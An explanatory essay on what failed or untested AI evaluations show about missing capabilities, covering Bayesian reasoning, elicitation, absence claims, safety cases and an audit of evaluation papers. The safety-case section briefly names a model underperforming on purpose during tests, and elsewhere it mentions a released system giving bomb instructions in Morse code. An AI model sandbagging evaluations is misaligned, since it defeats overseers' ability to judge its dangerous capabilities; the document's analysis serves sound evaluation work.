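# When a missing or failed test is evidence that an AI model lacks a capability

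## What an untested or failed task says about a model

AI evaluation is the practice of testing an AI model to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test models before and after release, often to establish that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a defended network unaided. Decisions about release and safeguards depend on such findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which developers set out these decisions, quotes one framework under which the developer runs deeper tests whenever the preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the science of evaluating frontier systems is still at an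 early stage, and current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

A capability is what a model can achieve on a stated family of tasks, given stated tools, effort and number of attempts. These conditions matter because a model that writes a working program on its twentieth try with a compiler may fail on its first try without one. An absence claim is the statement that a model lacks a capability, or has it only below a stated success rate. The task family includes every task the claim is about, but any test contains only some of them. Coverage is how well the tasks that evaluators ran represent the family. Many tests are benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method so that evaluators can compare models.

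Evaluators also have to get the model to show what it can do, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This work is called elicitation. Much of it goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action and feedback. *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives an early example. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft, but it played effectively once the Voyager project put a scaffold around it. The Voyager researchers only sent queries to GPT-4 and did not change the model itself. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what more or better effort would draw out.

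### Four reasons why nobody has seen a success

People often say a model cannot do something only because nobody has shown it succeeding. A lack of demonstrated success can arise in four ways, which people often confuse even though some are much stronger evidence than others.

In the simplest case, nobody ran a test. Evaluators test for what they have thought of, and CeSIA points out that they may overlook whole categories of capability. Less obviously, they may test components one at a time and miss consequential behaviour that comes from combining them, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards might fail. CeSIA's example is a system with permission to use outside tools that combines a model that plans well with another that has access to information. Evaluators may also overlook an input format. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research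 Priorities* mentions a system that was found, only after release, to consistently give bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

A second possibility is that evaluators tested a proxy, something related to the capability but easier or safer to measure. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, examines three common proxies and finds that each has a different fault, which the other two don't correct. Accuracy on questions about hazardous facts overstates the danger, since a model may know the facts and still refuse to share them. A refusal rate can understate the danger, because a model that refuses most requests may give usable content on the few it answers. The severity of harmful answers cannot measure risk by itself, because it exists only for the requests that the model answered.

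The best proxy for showing that a model lacks a capability is a step that every model with the capability must manage, because failing it is then evidence that the capability is missing. But evaluators can easily be wrong about which steps are necessary. Kalamang is a language with very few speakers, and the training data for Google's Gemini model in all likelihood contained none of it. CeSIA reports that Gemini still translated from Kalamang into English once researchers at Google DeepMind had put a grammar book and a dictionary into its prompt. Gemini would presumably have failed a vocabulary quiz without those books, although the quiz would have looked like a sensible proxy for translation.

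If the model attempted tasks from the family and failed, the evaluator has a null result for the capability itself, meaning a test in which the capability did not show. This is the only case that gives one. The model may have reached a real limit, or the evaluators may have failed to elicit the ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what models can do, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks (tasks in which a model takes many steps with tools). If so, a failure with the plainest prompt and no tools may be due more to how the model was tested than to a limit in the model.

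Finally, someone may have run the test but left the result out of the published account. To a reader, this looks the same as if no one had run the test, and it is probably the hardest case to detect from outside. The omission need not be in bad faith, since a short paper can't include everything and a laboratory may consider a result on weapons too sensitive to publish.

### What one failed test is worth

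The value of a failure follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let s be the test's sensitivity, the probability that a model with the capability passes. Let f be the false-pass rate, the probability that a model without the capability passes anyway, through a lucky guess, a leaked answer or lax marking. A capable model then fails with probability 1 − s and an incapable one with probability 1 − f. The likelihood ratio of a failure is the first of these divided by the second:

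likelihood ratio = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Multiplying the pre-test odds that the model has the capability by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 makes the capability very unlikely.

All the numbers that follow are hypothetical. Suppose that an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the model has the capability, which is odds of one to one, and that f is 0.02. If s is 0.9, the ratio is 0.10/0.98, or about 0.10, and a failure lowers the probability to about 9%. If s is only 0.2, the ratio is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, and the same failure lowers it only to about 45%. The table extends the example to other starting probabilities, again with f at 0.02.

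| Sensitivity of the test | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1% | 9% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 5% | 34% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

An evaluator might have good reason to start with a 90% probability that the model has the capability, as in the right-hand column, for instance because a slightly weaker model from the same developer already has it. After one failure, even on a sensitive test, that probability is still close to 50%, so it is sensible to ask what went wrong with the test. In the bottom row, a capable model passes no more often than an incapable one, so the test provides no evidence about the capability, however carefully the evaluators ran it.

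Evaluators seldom know s, but they can usually put bounds on it. If s is between 0.5 and 0.9, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to somewhere between 34% (when s is 0.5) and 9% (when s is 0.9). People who disagree about what a failed test shows often disagree about s without saying so.

If a model has not been tested, the likelihood ratio is 1. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains this with an example about bear tracks. Someone who never looks at the snow around a cabin has almost no chance of seeing tracks, whether or not a bear has visited, so not having seen any is no reason to doubt that a bear came. Stephens then adds a friend in the cabin who covers up every track, which makes even a careful search useless. A filter that blocks every answer on a subject has the same effect on an evaluation. Capable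 and incapable models both fail, so s and f are both zero and the ratio is again 1.

### The slogan about absence of evidence

People who discuss failed tests often rely on the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Its best-known scientific use is in medicine. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. The word implies that the trial showed there is no difference, when usually it only failed to show one.

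Their example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The investigators enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800, so the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance even if a clinically worthwhile difference existed. They nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their confidence interval (the range of true differences that the data left open) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. By convention, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference at all. In the rule for a failed test, s and f are therefore both about 0.05 and the likelihood ratio is about 1, which means the nonsignificant result was essentially no evidence about whether a worthwhile difference existed.

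Weak null results do not become strong evidence merely because there are many of them. Altman and Bland describe an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in patients who had had a heart attack. Only five trials found a significant effect on their own, but together the 24 showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Anyone who just counted the significant results would have wrongly concluded that the treatment didn't work, and the lack of significance in most trials did delay recognition of its value for a long time.

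The slogan is sound as a warning against small trials but false as a general principle. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, gave the reason in 2009 by comparing likelihoods, the probabilities that rival hypotheses confer on the same observation. An observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. If a search is more likely to find something when it exists than when it does not, then finding nothing is more probable when it does not exist, and so favours absence. In a model test, a failure favours absence if s, the chance of passing with the capability, exceeds f, the chance of passing without it. How strongly it does so depends on how far s exceeds f. With s at 0.03 and f at 0.02, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 49.7%. Sober thinks the slogan survives because, when evidence makes only a small difference, "it often seems harmless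 to say that it makes no difference".

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the earliest known use of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to a geological dispute of 1895, in which Thomas Sheppard credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He was disputing a theory that the sea had once covered much of the country and that floating ice had dropped the foreign boulders found there. Bell replied that a sea at that level would have left traces in innumerable places, yet geologists had found very few. He was entitled to this inference because he had first argued that traces would be plentiful and that glaciers had not removed them. Evaluators who argue from a failed test likewise need to show that the test should have revealed the capability if the model had it, and that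 nothing hid it.

According to Stephens, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" fails when someone is still uncertain about a hypothesis, has looked for evidence that would be more probable if the hypothesis were true, and has taken all relevant background knowledge into account. The slogan is right when nobody has looked. It is also right as a point about proof, since a failed search almost never establishes an absence with certainty. But few decisions about AI models can wait for certainty, so evaluators need a statement about probability.

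Brewer thinks that this probabilistic account leaves something out. Geologists who want to date the beginning of plate tectonics have little chance of finding rocks from the Earth's remote past, so on this account the absence of such rocks should count for almost nothing, yet some geologists base arguments on it. Brewer defends the practice because provisionally concluding that something was absent prompts useful inquiries, such as whether erosion would have destroyed the evidence. The same could hold for models, since a team that provisionally accepts "it cannot do this" has to ask which assumptions about prompts and tools support the conclusion. But this only justifies investigating further, and someone who must decide on safeguards needs a reason to believe the conclusion. Evaluators can also raise s by running the test again with better elicitation, whereas geologists cannot replace rocks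 that have been destroyed.

### Silence in a published report

Historians face a problem like that of the unreported result when a chronicler does not mention an event and they have to decide whether it took place. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out a rule for this that the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed in 2014. If the event took place, the chance of finding it in the record is roughly the product of three chances: that the chronicler noticed it, that he recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record survived if he made one.

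If a model has a capability, the probability that an evaluation report mentions it is the product of three probabilities: that the evaluators tested for it, that they elicited it if they tested for it, and that they reported it if they elicited it. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.43. Although each value is fairly high, the report would more likely than not omit a capability the model has. If reports never list a capability the model lacks, the likelihood ratio for an omission is 1 − 0.43, or 0.57. An omission would then lower a 50% prior probability that the model has the capability to only about 36%.

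Because the factors multiply, the weakest one limits how far silence can lower the probability that the model has the capability. With coverage at 0.6, silence could not bring that probability below about 29%, even if elicitation and reporting were perfect. Milstead gives comparable figures for historians. Three factors of 0.9 raise the probability that an event did not happen from 50% to 79%, but three factors of 0.67 raise it to less than 60%. Publishing a failure is therefore useful. If the same report stated that the evaluators had tested the capability and the model had failed, coverage and reporting would no longer be in doubt. Only the elicitation factor of 0.8 would remain, and the probability would fall from 50% to about 17% instead of 36%.

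The reporting factor varies between capabilities because it depends on what the writer has to gain. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* analyses silence as the outcome of a conflict between what a source would like its audience to believe and constraints such as the need to be accurate. If a source would gladly make a claim but does not, it probably does not believe the claim. So if a developer would profit from announcing that its model is skilled at accountancy but publishes no such claim, that is some evidence that the model lacks the skill. The motive is reversed for hazardous capabilities. CeSIA suggests that companies may want to play down certain capabilities to avoid attention from regulators, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for eliciting dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. If the chance of reporting fell from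 0.9 to 0.3 for such reasons, silence would lower a 50% estimate that the model has the capability only to about 46%.

A source's silence is even weaker evidence when we know the source only through someone else's account. Milstead's main example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who inferred that the bishop Papias did not know the gospels of Luke and John because the church historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. That argument needs six factors, three for each writer, and if each is 0.6, the probability that Papias did not know the gospels is barely above 50%. A reader who relies on a news story or a survey article for what a developer's report did not find is in much the same position as Cassels.

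### What a success proves

Evaluators commonly treat a success as decisive and a failure as provisional, which is justified up to a point. A pass multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by s/f, where s is the probability that a capable model passes and f is the probability that an incapable one does. When few incapable models pass, a pass is strong evidence even if the test misses most capable models. With illustrative values of 0.2 for s and 0.02 for f, a pass multiplies the odds by ten, raising the probability of capability from 50% to 91%, while a failure lowers it from 50% to 45%.

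A model has a capability if at least one combination of prompts, tools and attempts within the stated limits works, and a single success shows such a combination. To claim that the model lacks the capability is to claim that every combination within those limits would fail, and evaluators have tried only a few. Failures are usually the weaker evidence because s is usually low, but better testing can raise it. If s were 0.98 and f 0.02, a success would multiply the odds that the model has the capability by 49, and a failure would divide them by 49.

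A test cannot definitively confirm a capability that extends beyond its tasks, so CeSIA's claim that evaluations can definitively confirm a capability is too strong. For example, a program could consist only of a table of the correct answers to the 500 questions in a benchmark on contract law. It would score 100% but could not answer any other question. Nobody could tell its answers on the benchmark from those of a program that had mastered the subject.

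Most people would dismiss the example of the look-up table because no actual language model is one. They know this from how models work and how models have performed on unfamiliar questions, and could not learn it from the score alone. A model trained on some of the benchmark's answers is somewhere between the table and the master of the subject, and we can't tell where from its score.

If the claim is only that the program can answer those 500 questions, a full score proves it. If the claim is that the program can answer questions of contract law, a full score from a table of memorised answers is a false pass, and f is the chance that an incapable model has memorised them. Sensitivity also depends on the claim, since a test that a model fails may be a thorough check of a narrow claim but a weak check of a broad one. Neither s nor f has a value until somebody has stated which tasks, tools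 and number of attempts the claim covers.

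## Stating the absence claim before testing

People make absence claims such as "AI cannot diagnose" in conversation, in headlines and quite often in research abstracts. This claim is too vague to test. It leaves open which system, which illnesses, how often the system must be right and what help it has, so two teams could run careful tests, get opposite results and both be correct. Evaluators who settle these details only after seeing the results can also adjust the claim, perhaps without noticing, until the results support it. They can avoid both problems by writing out the whole claim before they run the test.

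### The fields of a claim

A full claim specifies the model and version, the task family, the success rate, the user and their effort, tools and budget, the date, and the events that would void the claim. The table fills in these fields for a hypothetical study of diagnosis, with illustrative figures. *Frontier Lag* describes a similar hypothetical study, in which researchers give a bare prompt and no tools to GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis.

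| Field | What "AI cannot diagnose" leaves open | A version that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Any AI system, present or future | One named snapshot of GPT-4o mini, with no further training |
| Task family | Any patient, any illness, any kind of evidence | Written notes on adults arriving at an emergency department, without images |
| Success rate | Never right, or right less often than a doctor | Correct diagnosis among the first three suggestions in fewer than 60% of cases |
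| User and effort | Anyone from a worried patient to a team of engineers | A doctor who pastes in the notes with a one-line request |
| Tools and budget | Anything or nothing | No web search or other tools, one attempt per case |
| Date | None | Tests run in March 2026 |
| Voiding events | None | A new snapshot, further training on medical cases, or a scaffold that lets the model ask for more information |

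The rewritten claim is less quotable, but a test could disprove it. It is also narrow. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system would learn little from it, because the hospital would probably use a stronger model with tools. The fields have to fit the decision the claim is meant to inform. Otherwise a developer could always make a true but useless absence claim by assuming a user who barely tries.

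Naming the model in an absence claim requires deciding what counts as part of it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with the trained network at its core, which takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every possible next token. They treat everything around the network as background conditions, including the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores and any filter on the answers. Further training changes the network, so by this definition it produces a new model. They regard the boundary as largely conventional, and suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation of the model should count as part of it.

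Evaluators have to say which system an absence claim covers, since a product can lack a capability that the network inside it has. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a perfect filter that stops every harmful output of some kind, so that the product cannot produce such outputs but the network still can. An absence claim about the product holds only while the filter is in place, and a developer cannot keep it in place after releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).

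An absence claim also needs to specify a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how reinforcement learning affects reasoning, defines capability on a task by the probability that the model solves it within a computing budget. It treats success as effectively impossible below a threshold very close to zero, and as reliable above a much higher one. Many tasks lie in between, where the model sometimes succeeds, so "cannot" might mean "not reliably" or "practically never". The difference matters for some uses. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts is little help to a doctor who asks once, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 63% chance of at least one success.

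How hard evaluators must try to elicit a capability depends on which users the claim covers. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) consider how a developer could argue that a model cannot do serious harm in cyberattacks. They accept that limited elicitation may be enough when the claim is about unsophisticated attackers, but say that a claim about sophisticated ones needs much more thorough elicitation. Evaluators also have to say whether the claim is about the model working alone or with a person. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with a model that cannot create any by itself.

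Some claims go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A claim about fixed weights in one named scaffold does not, but a claim about what users can achieve with any software then available can become false when somebody writes better software, as happened when the Voyager project's scaffold enabled GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Open claims of this kind need a date and a list of events after which nobody should rely on them without new tests. The list should almost always include new scaffolds, further training and a release of the weights, since each gives users something that the evaluators did not have. A cautious evaluator also sets the success threshold low enough to leave a margin for elicitation that nobody has tried yet.

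### How often research papers leave the fields out

*Frontier Lag* attempts to measure how far published research falls short of this. David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor fixed their analysis plan in advance, then searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. The search produced 112,303 candidates. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Gringras and Salahshoor each coded a sample of papers by hand, and used 231 of them to correct for errors in the automatic coding.

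They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a class rather than the models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Of the 4,757 full texts they could process for this purpose, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Among papers that tested models able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or about 1%, reported every setting that applied to their model.

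The audit measures how far the models tested in papers were behind the frontier, meaning the strongest model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a scale that puts GPT-5 at 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model from the same developer, Anthropic.

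That figure depends heavily on assumed dates. Where a paper gave no test date, an omission the authors criticize, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if they assumed no delay, and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median was only 3.52. The evidence is therefore strong that papers tend to test models behind the frontier, but much weaker that those models are almost a whole generation behind.

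The audit also does not show that the papers' conclusions are false. Its authors reran none of the studies, and a paper that found an old model poor at legal reasoning may well be right about the newest one too. If outdated models caused many of the reported failures, papers with negative conclusions would probably have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did. The authors checked this and found a small difference in the opposite direction, which was not statistically significant.

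The audit does support the more modest complaint that readers often cannot tell what a reported failure is evidence about. A clinician who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis cannot know whether the finding covers the system she uses. To address this, *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist and estimates that its core would take about two sentences in a methods section. Those sentences would give the exact model version, the scope of the capability claim and, for models with a reasoning mode, whether it was on.

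### What it is for a model to have a capability

Even a claim with every field filled in uses the word "cannot", and people disagree about what that word means. On the usual view, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think this view is nearly right, but that it counts coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

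They therefore add a condition. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. For short, they say that the model would succeed if it "tried", although they do not assume that models have intentions. To test for trying, they suggest changing the input and watching the output. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model that is merely obeying the instruction to say 57 will fail the first check.

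To test an absence claim, Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators run many tasks under several sets of background conditions, discard every output where the model did not try, and calculate the success rate from the rest. Under this protocol, the model lacks the capability only if no set of conditions gives reliable success on the tasks it tried. Suppose a model refuses 150 of 200 tasks, attempts the other 50 and succeeds on 45. Its plain score would be 22.5%, which looks like inability, but its score under the protocol would be 90%.

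If the model refuses all 200 tasks, the evaluators have nothing to score and have not measured inability. Even the 90% figure needs some caution, because the 50 tasks the model attempted may have been the easiest. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts, and suggest that evaluators in this position might examine the model's internal states as well as its answers.

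One objection to Harding and Sharadin's account concerns a model that can never try. Suppose a developer trained a model so successfully against hate speech that no prompt would lead it to attempt any. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and the account would then imply that it has the ability. Philosophers raised the same difficulty in the 1960s against similar accounts of what people can do. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could amend the account to require that the model have a practically available action that would typically succeed if the model tried it. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces text amounting to that action. Here that probability is zero, so the amended account implies that the model no longer has the ability.

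The amendment deals with the imagined case, but it is hard to apply to a real one. Evaluators cannot try every prompt, so they will rarely know that the probability is zero rather than very small. Real training of this kind is also far from perfect. Harding and Sharadin note that a little further training undoes it, and they take this as one sign that the underlying capability was there all along. Much of the dispute disappears if evaluators state in the claim whether the user may train the model further. If the user may, success after brief training counts against the claim, and evaluators don't have to decide whether the untrained model "really" had the ability.

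### Safety cases that argue from inability

When the claim concerns a dangerous capability, some developers and researchers want to make it part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines how safety cases apply to advanced AI, traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The simplest kind is an inability argument. In the sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer argues that the system could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to, and supports this by showing that the system stays below a number of capability "red lines". The condition "even if it attempted to" is much the same as the one Harding and Sharadin add, and it is demanding because a record of refusals is not evidence that the system would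 fail if it tried.

Goemans and colleagues worked out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks. It starts from the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and replaces it, step by step, with claims that a test could support. The developer first describes specific routes to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest routes, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

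The developer then picks proxy tasks for each route. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer sets the pass mark by measuring how well people do on these challenges using only internet search. The model fails to "uplift" the non-expert if it does not raise that person's performance to the level of the next tier of attacker, whom the template calls a cybersecurity apprentice. The lowest-level claim in the argument states a test result, for example that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks.

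Each step from the broad claim down to that result depends on a further assumption, which Goemans and colleagues write down as a side-claim. One side-claim is that the proxy tasks are good indicators of real attacks. Another is that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities as fully as the chosen attacker could. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons a step might fail. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and a hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators and so elicit more of the model's abilities. The template gives no evidence for some side-claims and labels them as assumptions.

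This openness about assumptions is the main benefit of the method, since critics can point to the step they reject. It also shows how many assumptions the argument depends on. The template treats each claim as either true or false, but its authors suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. The argument requires, among other things, that the tasks, the pass mark and the test set-ups are adequate, that the results contain no material error, that the elicitation effort was sufficient and that the model did not underperform on purpose. If a developer is 95% sure of each of these six claims, and they are independent, the probability that all six hold is about 74%. If one of them fails, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show it.

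Parts of the 2024 template are out of date. It focuses on models that assist human attackers and calls autonomous attacks by AI systems speculative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's GPT-6 Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A claim that assumes a human user would miss much of the danger from such a model.

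Goemans and colleagues did plan for their argument to stop holding. They accept that nobody can test in advance for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so they ask the developer to monitor how people use the model and to commit to two written procedures, one for revising the safety case when circumstances change and one for taking the model offline quickly if the case is failing. They acknowledge that harm might come faster than the monitoring can detect it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, withdrawal does little because other people have copies, so a safety case for an open model needs more foresight from the start.

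*Clear, Compelling Arguments* likewise describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. Developers already amend some of their documents after release. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) twice revised the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. One revision added updated alignment evaluation results, and the other, on 29 September, added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A product like this is a good example of a voiding event. Anyone who had claimed earlier that month, based on tests in a chat window, that Astra could not complete some long task should have reopened the question.

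### The standard of proof and the words of the verdict

Besides stating the absence claim, evaluators need to set a pass mark before testing, such as the apprentice baseline, and decide how small the remaining probability of the capability must be for them to declare the claim established. If they choose either after seeing the results, they can make almost any result sufficient.

Setting the limit before testing lets evaluators check whether the planned test could meet it. The table gives the sensitivity a test needs for a single failure to bring the probability of the capability below a given limit, again with a false-pass rate of 0.02.

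| Probability before the test | To get below 20% | To get below 5% | To get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Already below | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

An evaluator who is 90% confident that a model has a capability, and wants a failed test to lower that below 5%, needs a test that at least 994 out of 1,000 models with the capability would pass. No one is likely to have such a test, so the evaluator should know before starting that a pass would show the capability but a failure would leave the question open. Whether several failures could lower the figure enough is partly a statistical question.

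Goemans and colleagues put a qualitative limit on risk at the top of their template because nobody can yet evaluate quantitative limits reliably, and a number would suggest more rigour than exists. Their concern about precision is fair, but it is less persuasive as a reason to give no number at all. If an evaluator won't say whether the limit is nearer 1% or 20%, readers can't check the verdict against the evidence.

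The limit also clarifies the phrases developers use to report results. "Not found" means only that the capability did not show up in testing, which is true after any failed test, however insensitive. "Ruled out" means that the probability that the model has the capability is now below the limit. "Cannot rule out" means that the probability is not below the limit, so it could be anywhere from just above the limit to near certainty. Readers tend to take "not found" to mean "ruled out" and "cannot rule out" to mean "probably present", but neither inference is safe.

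OpenAI changed its wording about Astra as evidence came in. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is a level in its Preparedness Framework, which ties levels of capability to safeguards. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

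In August OpenAI did not claim that Astra had the capability, only that its evidence of absence was not good enough. The September verdict was a positive claim, which needed evidence of what the model could do. Between the two, "cannot rule out" was an interim status with consequences, as it is in the safety framework quoted earlier, where it triggers deeper tests. Without such a consequence, the phrase commits a developer to very little. Even OpenAI's description of the Critical level is incomplete. It covers tools, access and the lack of human guidance, but not how many systems count as "many", how often the model must succeed, or at what cost.

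### Who has to prove what

Where the evidence falls short of the limit, somebody still has to act, and the choice is between treating the model as if it had the capability and treating it as if it did not. Both can be wrong. Let p be the probability that the capability is present after testing, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of unnecessary precautions. Treating the capability as absent has an expected cost of p × M. Treating it as present costs (1 − p) × F, if for simplicity the precautions work perfectly and cost nothing when they are needed. Presuming presence is therefore the cheaper policy when

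p > F / (F + M)

If overlooking a capability would be 19 times as bad as taking needless precautions, evaluators should presume the capability is present whenever its probability is above 5%. This threshold falls to 1% if overlooking the capability would be 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad. The threshold should be somewhat higher if the precautions only partly work, because they then prevent less harm.

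There are good reasons to presume that a model has capabilities such as attacking infrastructure. M may be very large, and a mistaken release of weights is irreversible. The developer also chooses the tests and benefits from finding that the capability is absent, a problem Goemans and colleagues recognise when they list the choice of easy-to-fail tasks among their defeaters. A developer given the benefit of the doubt would have little reason to look harder. Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to build more sensitive tests, because only those could meet that burden. Caution under uncertainty turned out to be right for Astra, although one case can't establish how often it would be.

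The case against starts with the burden that precautions place on users as well as developers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse. They could slow or stop tasks, including long-running ones and ones unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI had concluded that Astra had the capability, so these disruptions came with some protection. If OpenAI had been wrong, users would have faced the same disruptions for no benefit.

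A blanket presumption also has no natural end, because no finite set of failures makes p exactly zero. For almost any model and capability, a critic can say that nobody has ruled the capability out. The presumption therefore needs a trigger, such as success on preliminary tests or the presence of the capability in a weaker model.

With useful capabilities, the worse mistake is often to presume that the model has them. A hospital that wrongly presumes a model can diagnose may harm patients, whereas one that wrongly presumes it cannot will miss a benefit until somebody runs a better test. It therefore makes sense to presume absence and expect the seller to prove otherwise. Both presumptions can apply to the same model. A developer could reasonably have to show that its model can read a scan before a clinic relies on it and, before the public gets access, that it cannot design a pathogen. In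 either case, whoever has the burden of proof should know beforehand which results would meet it. If a developer presumes that a dangerous capability is present but never says what evidence would change its mind, it will keep the safeguards whatever the tests show, which leaves little reason to run them.

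## Checking that the tests covered the capability

Once an absence claim names a task family, evaluators can make a coverage map to compare that family with the tasks they ran. They list the parts of the family, match each test to a part, mark the parts that have no test, and ask whether anything links the tested parts to the untested ones. They should draw up the list from the claim before they look at the tests, ideally with people who do the work in question, because a list made from the tests would leave out the untested parts.

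### A coverage map and its gaps

The table maps the hypothetical diagnosis study, whose claim was that GPT-4o mini includes the correct diagnosis among its first three suggestions in fewer than 60% of emergency cases. All figures are illustrative.

| Part of the task family | Share of patients | Cases tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain and breathlessness | 30% | 120 | 55% |
| Infections | 25% | 100 | 50% |
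| Injuries | 15% | 60 | 40% |
| Mental-health crises | 20% | 0 | Unknown |
| Poisonings and drug reactions | 10% | 0 | Unknown |

The model's success rate on the tested parts is 50% when each part is weighted by its share of patients, but those parts cover only 70% of patients. Its overall rate could be anywhere from 35%, if it is wrong about everyone else, to 65%, if it is right about all of them, so the tests alone don't settle the claim that the rate is below 60%. For the claim to be false, the model would have to be right about roughly 83% of the untested patients. A doctor might think that unlikely for a model that is right only half the time elsewhere, or she might think that poisonings are easier because the notes often name the substance. Either way, the verdict depends on her reasons, so they belong in the report next to the scores.

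The calculation works because the claim is about an average. A claim that a model cannot help with any route to a cyberattack is much more fragile, because it is false if the model can help with even one untested route, however badly it did on the others.

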